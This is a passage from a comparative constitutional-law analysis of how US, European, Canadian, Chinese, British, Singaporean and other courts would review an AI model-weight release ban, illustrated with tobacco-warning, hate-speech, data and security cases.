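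Commercial speech, such as advertising, has its own rules. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity, and set out a version of intermediate scrutiny for limits on truthful advertising of lawful products. The government's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it and go no further than necessary. The court was more lenient in *Zauderer* (1985), where Ohio required a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that clients who lost might still owe court costs. Under the resulting test, called Zauderer review, a required disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome (Sokhansanj and Arnold, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, 2026). Most disclosure laws pass once a court decides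 that this test applies, but courts disagree about when it does, and several recent rulings have narrowed it.

The *Central Hudson* test is the closest American counterpart to proportionality review in free speech law. Its questions roughly match legitimate aim, suitability and necessity, but it has no final balancing step. A judge who finds that a law works and goes no further than necessary is therefore supposed to uphold it, even if the gain is small and the loss of speech is large.

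### Why the label usually settles the case

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, three courts applied three different levels of scrutiny to a Texas law that required websites with a lot of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. An appeals court applied rational-basis review and let it take effect. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. Nearly all the argument at the Supreme Court was about which test to use.

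Whether a law is labeled content-neutral or content-based matters so much partly because the label decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to content-neutral laws, Congress may act on a reasonable prediction. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, accepting Congress's prediction that the stations would otherwise go under. California relied on that ruling to defend a ban on selling violent video games to children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court replied that the cable case had involved a content-neutral law. California's law was content-based, so the state carried the risk of uncertainty, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice." The studies linking games to aggression were mixed, and the state lost.

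The government usually loses under strict scrutiny, but not always. In *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*, Adam Winkler (2006) found that about 30 percent of laws survived it in federal rulings from 1990 to 2003, and that the rate was about 22 percent in free speech cases. The choice of test is still the best single predictor of the result.

In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the US Supreme Court rejected a balancing test for deciding which speech the First Amendment protects. The government, defending a ban on videos of animal cruelty, had proposed that courts weigh the value of the speech against its costs to society. The court called that idea "startling and dangerous." It reasoned that the First Amendment already reflects a judgment that the benefits of limiting the government outweigh the costs, and that judges may not reopen that judgment whenever some speech seems worthless. This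 is almost the opposite of Alexy's view, in which a right is a principle that judges must weigh afresh in each case.

The US Supreme Court has gone furthest in rejecting proportionality in gun cases. Stephen Breyer, then a justice, argued in a 2008 dissent that judges should ask whether a gun law's burden on self-defence was "out of proportion" to its benefits. The majority refused, but lower courts later developed a compromise in which they used history to decide whether a law affected the right to bear arms and, if it did, applied intermediate or strict scrutiny. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the scrutiny stage as "one step too many." New York had required people to show a special need for self-defence before they could carry a concealed handgun. Under *Bruen*, courts don't consider evidence that such a rule saves lives. The government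 must show that the rule fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns.

Using that method, an appeals court struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under domestic violence restraining orders because it found no historical law similar enough. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling 8–1 in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), explaining that a modern law need only fit the principles behind the old ones.

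*Bruen* did not change the tests for speech, and it does not represent the American approach to rights in general. American judges do use proportionality in some areas, such as deciding whether a prison sentence is grossly excessive. But *Bruen* makes the present Supreme Court unlikely to adopt proportionality review for AI laws, regardless of how many other countries use it. A historical test would also be hard to apply to AI, since there were no eighteenth-century rules about model weights to compare with modern ones.

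### Does the First Amendment cover AI?

American courts have dealt with parts of this question since the 1990s, starting with computer code. The slogan "code is speech" comes from three older cases, which support it less well than people often assume.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and US export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him because cryptographers used source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other. The court gave no opinion on object code, the version that computers run. The ruling has no legal force because the court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government then settled (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

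In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court went further and treated all source code as protected. It compared code to a musical score, which few people can read but musicians use to communicate, and said that intermediate scrutiny should apply. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court held that code is never speech when a programmer is only giving commands to a computer, but can be speech when one programmer shares it with another. It also applied intermediate scrutiny, and it upheld the law against distributing the program because the law targeted what the program did.

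The most important 2026 ruling on this question is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, from the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey. The state had made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey without a manufacturer's licence files that program a 3D printer to make a firearm. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, sued and lost. Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code", and that anyone seeking protection must show that the restricted use of the code expresses ideas. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates.

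Krause rejected the comparison to a musical score because a score has no purely functional use, while code can perform a function without expressing anything. An aeronautical chart was a better comparison because it conveys information, but courts treat it as a product, more like a compass than a book. The company lost because it listed its file types without explaining what any of them communicated, and it turned down a chance to add that explanation. The court therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech.

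This reading is not settled law. Defense Distributed (2026) argues in its petition to the Supreme Court that the Third Circuit has split from other appeals courts by requiring proof of expressiveness beyond the code itself. New Jersey first chose not to respond, but the justices asked for a response, and the state filed it on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket page, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether to hear the case.

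The question of coverage has also come up with social media feeds. Florida and Texas had limited platforms' freedom to remove posts, and the lower courts disagreed about the laws. One held that a platform exercises its own protected speech when it removes a post or ranks it lower, as the Civitas Institute recounts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority opinion also said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content rules, but it left open the case of a feed that only follows what users click on. Justice Amy Coney Barrett separately wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the removal of hateful posts to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* takes such remarks as a sign that some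 justices doubt that an AI system simply extends its user's will, although AI was not formally at issue in the case.

In August 2026, a federal trial court in San Jose refused to suspend a California law that requires parental consent before a platform can show children a personalised feed and limits such feeds to an hour a day by default. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the court's reasoning amounts to protecting the choice to block a post but not the choice to recommend one. Masnick (2026), who wrote the article, thinks this makes no sense. The distinction does look odd, because putting one post higher always puts another one lower. But if other courts adopt it, an AI developer would find it easier to claim protection for what its model refuses to say than for what the model produces in response to a particular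 user.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the suit go ahead. She wrote that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that the court was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", according to Legal Newsline. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the output, as the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reports. The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed either point.

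The argument against First Amendment coverage of AI output is that speech needs a speaker who means something by it. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that language models have no intentions, so their output is not speech and users have no speech right to receive it. The usual answer relies on listeners' rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign communist propaganda by post, although the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. TechFreedom makes this argument in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), and Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, also concludes that the law protects many chatbot outputs.

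*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers a middle position that seems the most likely to last. Someone who writes an essay or a campaign leaflet with a model is speaking and using the model as a tool, so the First Amendment probably protects that person. The model has no speech rights of its own. It is much less clear how this applies to a system that acts for hours without instructions. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told a panel in September that there was "no extreme answer", and that some of what developers do to build chatbots is expressive (transcript, Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026).

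More rulings are coming. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a lawsuit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Most are damages claims, so judges may well settle the First Amendment status of AI output in those cases before they hear one about a frontier safety law.

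### The release ban in an American court

The release ban would have to come from Congress, so suppose Congress passes it. Mark and Scher point out that courts now want clear congressional authority before an agency decides a question of major importance, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only "a narrow path" for federal rules on open-weight models.

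Most of the published analysis holds that the First Amendment does not cover weights. Rozenshtein contrasts a toy model's source code, which anyone who knows some Python can follow, with its weights, a list of numbers that even an expert cannot read. People use weights to make a computer do something, not to communicate with each other. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion and add that training algorithms probably are protected, because engineers write, read and discuss them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, describe releasing weights as conduct, not speech. The Third Circuit's questions also suggest that weights are not protected, since the immediate recipient of weights is a machine and their main purpose is to make it work.

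The company could reasonably reply that researchers exchange weights to study them, which looks like communication between experts. Rozenshtein answers this with an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: handing someone a padlock is the best way to show how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. The company could also argue that its users need the weights to speak and to receive information. The government can't ban a video game by calling its code functional, after all. That argument is weaker against this ban, because users could still reach the model through the company's servers. Paradis made a bolder claim in Lawfare in 2024, arguing that language models are themselves "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. As recently as October, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, called the question unclear.

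If weights are not covered, rational-basis review applies and the ban stands. A few expert warnings would be plenty.

If the First Amendment covers model weights, the next question is whether the ban is content-based. The government would argue that the ban restricts what a file can do, as in *Junger* and *Corley*, so intermediate scrutiny applies. The company would argue that an evaluation of biological weapons risk largely measures what the model tells people, so the ban depends on the content of the model's answers. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Human rights advocates wanted to train groups on the US terrorism list in peaceful methods, and the court treated the law as content-based because its application to them depended on whether their speech passed on a "specific skill". The court still upheld the law, deferring to the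 government's view of the danger, so the company could lose even if a court found the ban content-based.

The table uses the three grades of evidence from Alexy's formula. The American entries are rough predictions, since no court has decided such a case.

| How the court classifies the ban | Evidence not evidently false (1/4) | Evidence plausible (1/2) | Evidence reliable (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
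| Weights not covered: rational-basis review | Law stands | Law stands | Law stands |
| Covered, content-neutral: intermediate scrutiny | Could go either way | Law probably stands | Law stands |
| Covered, content-based: strict scrutiny | Law falls | Law probably falls | Law probably stands if nothing milder works |
| *Proportionality review, moderate interference* | *Right prevails* | *Legislature may choose* | *Law stands* |

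An American court's answer depends almost entirely on which legal category the case falls into. Better evidence would change a proportionality court's decision, but it would make no difference in an American court if the First Amendment doesn't cover the model weights.

The American version still includes a necessity test, but in a different form. Under strict scrutiny, the company could defeat the ban by showing that filtering dangerous material out of the training data works just as well. Under intermediate scrutiny, that argument would help only if the ban burdened far more speech than necessary. The government would also have to show that the ban does some good. That depends partly on what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "marginal risk", meaning how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and technologies already pose. If equally capable weights were already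 on the internet, the ban's benefit would be hard to prove.

Strict scrutiny gives little weight to the severity of the burden. In the proportionality analysis, the interference was moderate because the company could still sell access and describe its work, but those freedoms count for little under this test. A content-based law gets the same test whether it burdens speakers slightly or severely, and the town in *Reed* lost over rules about the size of signs.

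The two approaches also differ in how they treat a company that has no speech claim. In Europe, the company can still invoke the freedom to conduct a business, so a court will check, if only lightly, whether the ban is necessary. In the United States, the ban gets rational-basis review, which almost every law passes. The law professor Jamal Greene, in *How Rights Went Wrong* (2021), connects this to the strength of American rights. If a right defeats nearly every law that restricts it, judges have a strong reason to define the right narrowly. An American frontier AI company could therefore end up with either much more protection than a German one or much less.

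The analysis above assumes a flat ban. If Congress instead required developers to get a licence before publishing weights, a company whose weights count as speech could challenge the requirement as a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. Vagle recommends including First Amendment safeguards in any licensing scheme before courts settle whether weights are speech.

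### Courts that cannot set a statute aside

China's constitution lists many rights, including freedom of speech, but it gives the power to supervise its enforcement to the national legislature (the National People's Congress) and its Standing Committee, not to the courts. The Supreme People's Court tried a larger role in 2001, when it let Qi Yuling claim damages under her constitutional right to education after someone had used her name and exam results to take her college place. It withdrew that ruling in 2008. Under its 2016 rules on civil judgments, judges may not cite the constitution as the legal basis for a decision, though they may discuss its principles in their reasoning.

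Chinese law does include proportionality, but for official decisions rather than legislation. In a 1999 case, the planning bureau in Harbin had ordered a company to demolish parts of a building that blocked the view of a protected one. The Supreme People's Court agreed that the company had broken the planning rules, but found that the bureau had ordered clearly more demolition than was needed to clear the view. It explained that officials should achieve their aim with the least possible harm to the person affected, which is in effect the necessity test. Since 2015, the Administrative Litigation Law has allowed courts to annul official decisions that are "clearly inappropriate".

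An AI developer in China could therefore challenge the size of a fine, or an order to shut down a service when a correction would have been enough, but it couldn't challenge the statute behind the order. Much of China's AI regulation consists of rules that ministries and agencies issue, including the 2023 measures on generative AI services. Judges have slightly more discretion with these rules, because the law requires them to base their decisions on statutes but only to "refer to" agency rules. A judge can decline to apply an agency rule that conflicts with a statute but can't annul the rule.

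Constitutional complaints go to the Standing Committee instead. Any citizen or organisation may ask it to review regulations from the central government or a province, though not the legislature's own statutes. These complaints sometimes have an effect, as in 2019, when the Standing Committee abolished a system that had let the police detain sex workers for up to two years without trial. Keith Hand's *Resolving Constitutional Disputes in Contemporary China* (2011) describes how such disputes tend to end through bargaining and consultation, not rulings. To judge whether China will keep a shared AI rule, a foreign government should look at what the Party and the ministries want, because the courts will neither block the rule nor force the state to keep it.

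British courts, like China's, cannot set a statute aside, but they do review statutes for proportionality under the Human Rights Act 1998, using much the same four steps as Canada's courts. Before declaring an Act incompatible with human rights, they must try to interpret it so that it complies, and they can depart far from its ordinary meaning to do so. In *Ghaidan v. Godin-Mendoza* (2004), the House of Lords read a housing law that protected someone living with a tenant "as his or her wife or husband" to include same-sex partners.

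If no such reading is possible, a judge can issue a declaration of incompatibility. Courts have issued more than 40 since the Act took effect in 2000, and higher courts overturned some of them. The government has usually responded by changing the law. The best-known exception is the blanket ban on prisoners voting, which a Scottish court declared incompatible in 2007. Parliament never repealed it, though the government later made small administrative changes. A company that wins only a declaration can take its case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Britain under international law.

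British courts can, however, strike down the regulations that ministers make under an Act. In *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury* (2013), the Supreme Court overturned an order that had shut an Iranian bank out of London's financial markets over Iran's nuclear programme. Both Houses of Parliament had approved the order, but the court found it disproportionate because the Treasury had singled out one bank without a good reason. Technical laws usually leave thresholds and test methods to regulations so that ministers can update them quickly. If a future British AI Act did the same, courts could not strike down the Act itself, but they could strike down the thresholds and test methods it depends on.

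In Singapore, by contrast, courts can strike down statutes but have refused to adopt proportionality. Article 14 of the constitution lets Parliament restrict speech as it considers "necessary or expedient" for purposes such as security and public order. *Chee Siok Chin v. Minister for Home Affairs* (2005) arose after police told four protesters outside a government building to leave. The High Court said proportionality had never "been part of Singapore law" and described it as more exacting than reasonableness, because it sometimes makes judges substitute their own view for the authorities'.

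Singapore's highest court set out the current test in *Wham Kwok Han Jolovan v. Public Prosecutor* (2020), a case about an activist who held a public discussion without a permit. The court asks whether the law restricts the right, whether Parliament considered the restriction necessary or expedient, and whether the law objectively falls within one of the purposes the constitution allows. It does not look for milder alternatives or weigh the law's benefits against the harm to the right. The release ban would pass easily because it serves public security. In 1998 the High Court struck down part of an anti-corruption statute, but the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling within months.

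### Where ten legal systems stand

| Test for limits on rights | Court can set a statute aside | Court can only declare a statute incompatible | Court cannot review a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality review | EU, Canada, South Korea, India, Australia (political communication only) | UK | |
| Case-by-case weighing, without fixed steps | Japan | | |
| Category-based review | US | | |
| Link to a purpose the constitution allows | Singapore | | |
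| No rights test for statutes | | | China |

A country's place in the table is a poor guide to how often its courts use their power. Japan's Supreme Court found statutes unconstitutional only 13 times between 1947 and July 2024. It weighs the need for a restriction against the right in question, borrows ideas from both German and American law, and usually defers. David Law (2011), in *Why Has Judicial Review Failed in Japan?*, traces this deference mainly to how the country selects its judges and to decades of rule by one conservative party. On an AI standard, Japan will probably behave more like Singapore than Germany.

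Australia has no national bill of rights, but its High Court infers a freedom of political communication from the constitution's provisions on elections. Since *McCloy v. New South Wales* (2015), most of the court's judges have used proportionality to decide whether a law burdens that freedom too much. Some have refused, including Stephen Gageler, who became chief justice in 2023. *Proportionality and Its Alternatives* (Stone 2020) sets out the disagreement. The dispute could affect a rule about AI-generated election material, but it would hardly affect a ban on publishing model weights, which has little to do with politics.

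India's courts can strike down statutes and apply a proportionality test, but Aparna Chandra's *Proportionality in India: A Bridge to Nowhere?* (2020) argues that the Supreme Court remains about as deferential as it was before adopting the test. South Korea's Constitutional Court strikes down statutes more readily, although doing so requires the votes of six of its nine judges. In Canada, a legislature can declare that a law will operate despite most Charter rights, including freedom of expression, for renewable periods of five years, as Quebec has done several times. A Canadian government that lost a case over an AI safety law could therefore ask its legislature to reinstate the law immediately. In the United States, reinstating such a law would require a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court decision overruling the earlier one.

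## Whether the test changes the result

The argument against shared AI standards depends on its fourth premise, that different tests give different results. No court has ruled on a release ban, so predictions about one can't show whether the premise is true. But courts using each test have ruled on very similar rules about cigarette packs, hate speech and personal data.

### Picture warnings on cigarettes

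Cigarette warnings are the closest match because there is already a shared international standard for them. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty with more than 180 parties, requires health warnings on at least 30 percent of a pack's main surfaces and recommends half or more. The parties later adopted guidelines that recommend pictures. The United States signed the treaty in 2004 and never ratified it, but in 2009 Congress set a very similar rule, requiring one of nine written warnings, with a colour picture, on the top half of the front and back of every pack.

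The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, chose the pictures in 2011. They included a man smoking through a hole in his throat and a woman crying, and each came with the phone number 1-800-QUIT-NOW. Five tobacco companies sued in Washington, and the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for them two to one in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012).

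The majority held that the lenient *Zauderer* test did not apply, partly because the pictures were not "purely factual". They were "primarily intended to evoke an emotional response", and some, such as the crying woman, gave no health information. The judges instead applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test, which requires evidence that a rule will work. The FDA's stated aim was to reduce smoking, and the judges found not "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would do that. Studies in Canada and Australia had found that such warnings made smokers think more about quitting, but the judges said none had shown that the warnings reduced smoking rates. The FDA also pointed to a worldwide consensus, and in a footnote the court listed 33 countries and territories with picture warnings and remarked that their constitutions "do not necessarily protect individual liberties as stringently" as the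 American one.

Four years later the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld larger warnings in *Philip Morris Brands*, under a tobacco directive that requires a picture and text over 65 percent of the front and back of each pack. The court applied the lenient "manifestly inappropriate" version of proportionality review. It relied on a statement in the tobacco treaty's guidelines that large picture warnings "provoke a greater emotional response" and increase smokers' motivation to quit. The US court had denied the FDA a lenient test because of its warnings' emotional effect, but here that effect counted in the EU's favour. The EU court did not ask for proof that fewer people would smoke, and it weighed the competing interests in a single sentence.

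The two courts judged slightly different claims. The EU court reviewed the warnings under the general principle of proportionality, and applied its test for free expression only to a separate ban on promotional claims on packs. That ban covers even true statements, such as how much tar a cigarette contains. The court upheld the ban too, because protecting health outweighed the companies' interest in spreading commercial information.

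The same American law later did much better in another American court, which complicates what had looked like strong support for the premise. In 2020 the FDA issued new warnings without the phone number and with realistic images of diseases drawn by a medical illustrator. It also changed its stated aim from reducing smoking to improving public understanding of the risks, which is much easier to prove. A trial judge in Texas still struck the rule down, partly because the government had not tried spending more on its own advertising or tested smaller warnings. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed him in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024). It held that *Zauderer* applied because a warning can upset people and still be factual, and it called the choice of test "outcome-determinative".

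The new pictures may not fully explain the change. In R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024), the companies told the Supreme Court that the old and new warnings were "materially identical". The law had also changed. In 2014, the full D.C. Circuit decided that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures that serve aims other than preventing deception. A post on law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, *5th Circuit allows image-based tobacco warnings* (2024), attributes the result to a sudden shift in the politics of commercial speech and says it would have seemed unlikely five years earlier.

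The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2024, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. That ended the free speech challenge in Texas, but the warnings still have not appeared. In 2025 a federal judge in Georgia cancelled the rule because the FDA had not shown the public key data while drafting it. The Fifth Circuit's *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), decided in August, kept the rule on hold because Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA required eleven. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) predicts that American packs will go without pictures for the foreseeable future. Congress ordered the warnings seventeen years ago, and the remaining obstacles have nothing to do with which test a court uses for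 rights.

Canada's Supreme Court reached different results in two tobacco cases using the same method. In 1995 it struck down a law that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and required unattributed health warnings. The government had offered almost no proof that milder rules would fail. Parliament then passed a narrower law with larger, attributed warnings, and the government defended it with extensive evidence. In *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-Macdonald Corp* (2007), the court upheld the whole scheme, including warnings on half of the pack, partly because many countries required warnings at least as large, a fact the D.C. Circuit gave no weight.

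The outcomes of these cases depended on how much evidence the court demanded, which varied almost as much within each method as between methods. None was decided by balancing, the one step that American tests lack.

### Hate speech, video games and prescription data

The results differ most on hate speech. James Keegstra, an Alberta secondary-school teacher, taught his pupils that Jews had created the Holocaust to gain sympathy, and prosecutors charged him with wilfully promoting hatred. In *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), Canada's Supreme Court upheld the law against this. Two years later, in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul*, all nine US justices voted to strike down a Minnesota city's ban on symbols that arouse anger on the basis of race or religion. The defendant was a teenager accused of burning a cross in a Black family's yard. Prosecutors could still have charged him under laws that did not single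 out the message, such as those against arson or trespass.

Proportionality review did not guarantee that Canada's hate speech law would be upheld. The vote in *Keegstra* was four to three, and Beverley McLachlin applied the same *Oakes* test in dissent and found that the law failed it. She doubted that prosecutions reduce hatred, noting that Germany had prosecuted antisemitic speech before Hitler came to power. European courts also don't always decide these cases by balancing. In 1994 Germany's Constitutional Court held that freedom of opinion does not cover Holocaust denial because it is a false statement of fact, much as American law treats fraud as unprotected speech.

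Video games are a less exact comparison. US courts struck down California's ban on selling violent games to children because the state's evidence was mixed. In Germany, shops may not sell a game rated 18 to a minor and risk a fine of up to €50,000 if they do. The closest ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court concerned a book, the pornographic novel *Josefine Mutzenbacher*. In 1990 the court said that legislators may assume such works harm young people even though science has not settled the question. But it required officials to weigh the artistic value of each work, and it overturned the decision to restrict this book because they had not done so.

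In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Vermont law on prescription records. Pharmacies were selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Vermont banned the sale and use of the records for marketing unless the doctor agreed, but researchers and others could still get them. The court struck down the law because it restricted one kind of speech, marketing, by one kind of speaker, drug companies. It suggested that a broader privacy law, which allowed sales only in a few justified circumstances, might have had a better chance of being upheld.

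In Europe the protection of personal data is a fundamental right, so a company's claim to sell data conflicts with the rights of the people the data describes. The European Court of Human Rights heard a comparable claim in *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi v. Finland* (2017). A Finnish publisher had printed the tax details of 1.2 million people and offered the data by text message. Finland's authorities stopped it from publishing the data in bulk, and the court found, by fifteen votes to two, that this did not violate free expression.

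These pairs all point the same way, but they are famous because they do. Lawyers seldom write about a rule that passed easily everywhere.

### When American courts uphold the law

American courts have also upheld several contested speech laws, mostly on national security grounds. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about training listed terrorist groups in peaceful methods, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that conclusions in this field often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". A year later, the Supreme Court refused to accept uncertain evidence about video games. The court considered both laws content-based, but their different aims can explain why the government needed so much less proof in *Holder*.

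*TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025) shows the same thing even more clearly. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned. The appeals court in Washington assumed that strict scrutiny applied, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, and both upheld the law, the Supreme Court unanimously. The justices relied on the danger that China could collect data on 170 million American users, not on fear of what China might make the app show people.

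That choice matters because the EU did act against foreign content. In March 2022 it banned the broadcasts of the Russian state channel RT, and the EU's lower court upheld the ban that July in *RT France v. Council*. The court found that the channel had justified the invasion of Ukraine, that the ban was temporary, and that milder measures, such as a warning banner, would not have worked as well. An American ban on a channel because of its message would be much harder to defend, because a 1965 ruling protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda. American judges also refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. A security aim helps the US government a lot when it regulates data, ownership or support for an enemy, but much less when it tries to stop a publication.

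Courts that use proportionality can be stricter about security than courts that don't. In 2004 Israel's Supreme Court, in *Beit Sourik*, reviewed about 40 kilometres of the barrier that the army was building in the West Bank. It accepted that the route served security and that no other route would protect Israelis equally well. It still rejected about 30 kilometres, because another route would have been slightly less safe but far less harmful to Palestinian farmers. The route failed only at the balancing step, so an American judge using strict scrutiny would have had no obvious ground for the same ruling. In April 2025 France's highest administrative court annulled the government's block on TikTok in New Caledonia, imposed during riots, because the block had no time limit and officials had not first looked for a milder measure. In *Holder*, a proportionality court might well have asked what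 harm a lesson in petitioning the United Nations would do. A security aim therefore narrows the difference between the two kinds of court, and can make the proportionality court the stricter one.

In the third American example, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas child-protection law requiring sexual websites to check users' ages. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny but wrote that the law might well have passed that test too. Britain and France, whose courts review such rules for proportionality, require similar checks.

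The *Paxton* majority also rejected strict scrutiny partly because, it said, that test would cast doubt on all age checks, including those that shops have long carried out in person. The justices thus chose a test partly by looking at which laws it would strike down. If judges generally do this, the choice of test partly follows from the result, and the difference between methods explains less about outcomes than it seems to.

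### One judge who used proportionality

Countries differ in their judges, constitutions and politics, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of proportionality review. Stephen Breyer's opinions allow a comparison with most of those factors held constant. In several cases he asked, in one form or another, whether a law harmed a right out of proportion to the good it did, while his colleagues decided the same case on the same evidence using the usual American tests.

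| Case | The court's ruling | Breyer's view |
|---|---|---|
| *Heller* (2008): handgun ban in Washington, D.C. | Struck down | Uphold |
| *Holder* (2010): training listed terrorist groups | Upheld | Read the law narrowly to protect most of the training |
| *Brown* (2011): sale of violent games to children | Struck down | Uphold |
| *Sorrell* (2011): marketing use of prescription data | Struck down | Uphold |
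| *Alvarez* (2012): lying about military medals | Struck down | Strike down |

Justice Breyer disagreed with the result in four of the five cases. In three he would have upheld a law that the majority struck down, and in *Holder* he would have protected more speech than the majority did. This pattern fits the matched pairs from abroad surprisingly well, including in the security case. But he is only one judge, and he tended to write separately when he disagreed, so four out of five overstates how often the method matters. In *Alvarez*, four justices applied strict scrutiny while Breyer and Kagan used something close to proportionality, and all six reached the same result.

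### What the counts can and cannot show

The available counts seem to show a large difference. Winkler found that 22 percent of American speech restrictions survived strict scrutiny, while Bredt and Dodek found that restrictions survived in 80 percent of the Canadian free expression cases they counted.

But the two studies counted different things. Winkler counted only laws that judges had already decided to review under strict scrutiny, and he included trial courts. Bredt and Dodek counted every free expression challenge that reached one court, which largely chooses its own cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American judges hear challenges to 100 laws that affect speech. They treat 40 as ordinary regulation, and all 40 survive. They apply an intermediate or lenient test to another 40, and 30 survive. They apply strict scrutiny to the last 20, and 4 survive. The overall survival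 rate is 74 percent, close to the Canadian figure, even though judges struck down 16 of the 20 laws they reviewed under strict scrutiny.

Winkler's numbers also show that the same test can produce very different results depending on the subject. Laws that burdened religious liberty survived strict scrutiny in 59 percent of cases, nearly three times the rate for speech.

Legislators and litigants distort the counts too. Canadian legislatures pass hate speech laws, but American ones rarely do because they know courts would strike them down, so those American laws hardly appear in the statistics. Companies also tend to sue when they think they have a chance and settle or comply when they don't. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that this selection pushes win rates towards 50 percent whatever the legal rule is. A fair comparison would need a random sample of similar laws, including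 unchallenged ones, and nobody seems to have collected such a sample.

### Why scholars disagree

Some scholars think the American tests are already close to proportionality. In *All Things in Proportion*, Mathews and Stone Sweet (2011) argue that US courts developed something like it in the late nineteenth century to judge state restrictions on trade, and that strict scrutiny began as a form of balancing that favoured rights. They think the later system of tiers made things worse, because judges who apply rational-basis review give up on protecting rights almost entirely, and the tests kept changing in areas such as sex equality and abortion. They want the Supreme Court to develop an American version of proportionality. If they are right, the gap between the American tests and proportionality comes from a few decades of doctrine and could close again.

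Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, agrees that several areas of US law already contain the idea of proportionality, including limits on prison sentences and on punitive damages, and she would like a moderate increase. But she makes an exception for free speech, which she thinks benefits from presumptions based on categories, and this exception matters a great deal for AI rules. She says one reason Americans distrust balancing is *Dennis v. United States* (1951), which upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. The court asked whether the "gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the invasion of free speech. People argue for rules against unlikely AI catastrophes in a very similar way, and American lawyers mostly remember *Dennis* as a mistake.

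According to *The Politics of Proportionality*, a review of his book, Jamal Greene thinks that the American treatment of rights as absolutes raises the stakes of social conflict, and that courts make this worse by declaring winners and losers. The tobacco cases fit this well. The same kind of warning needed almost no evidence under one legal classification, but under another it needed proof that is hardly ever available before a public health measure is adopted.

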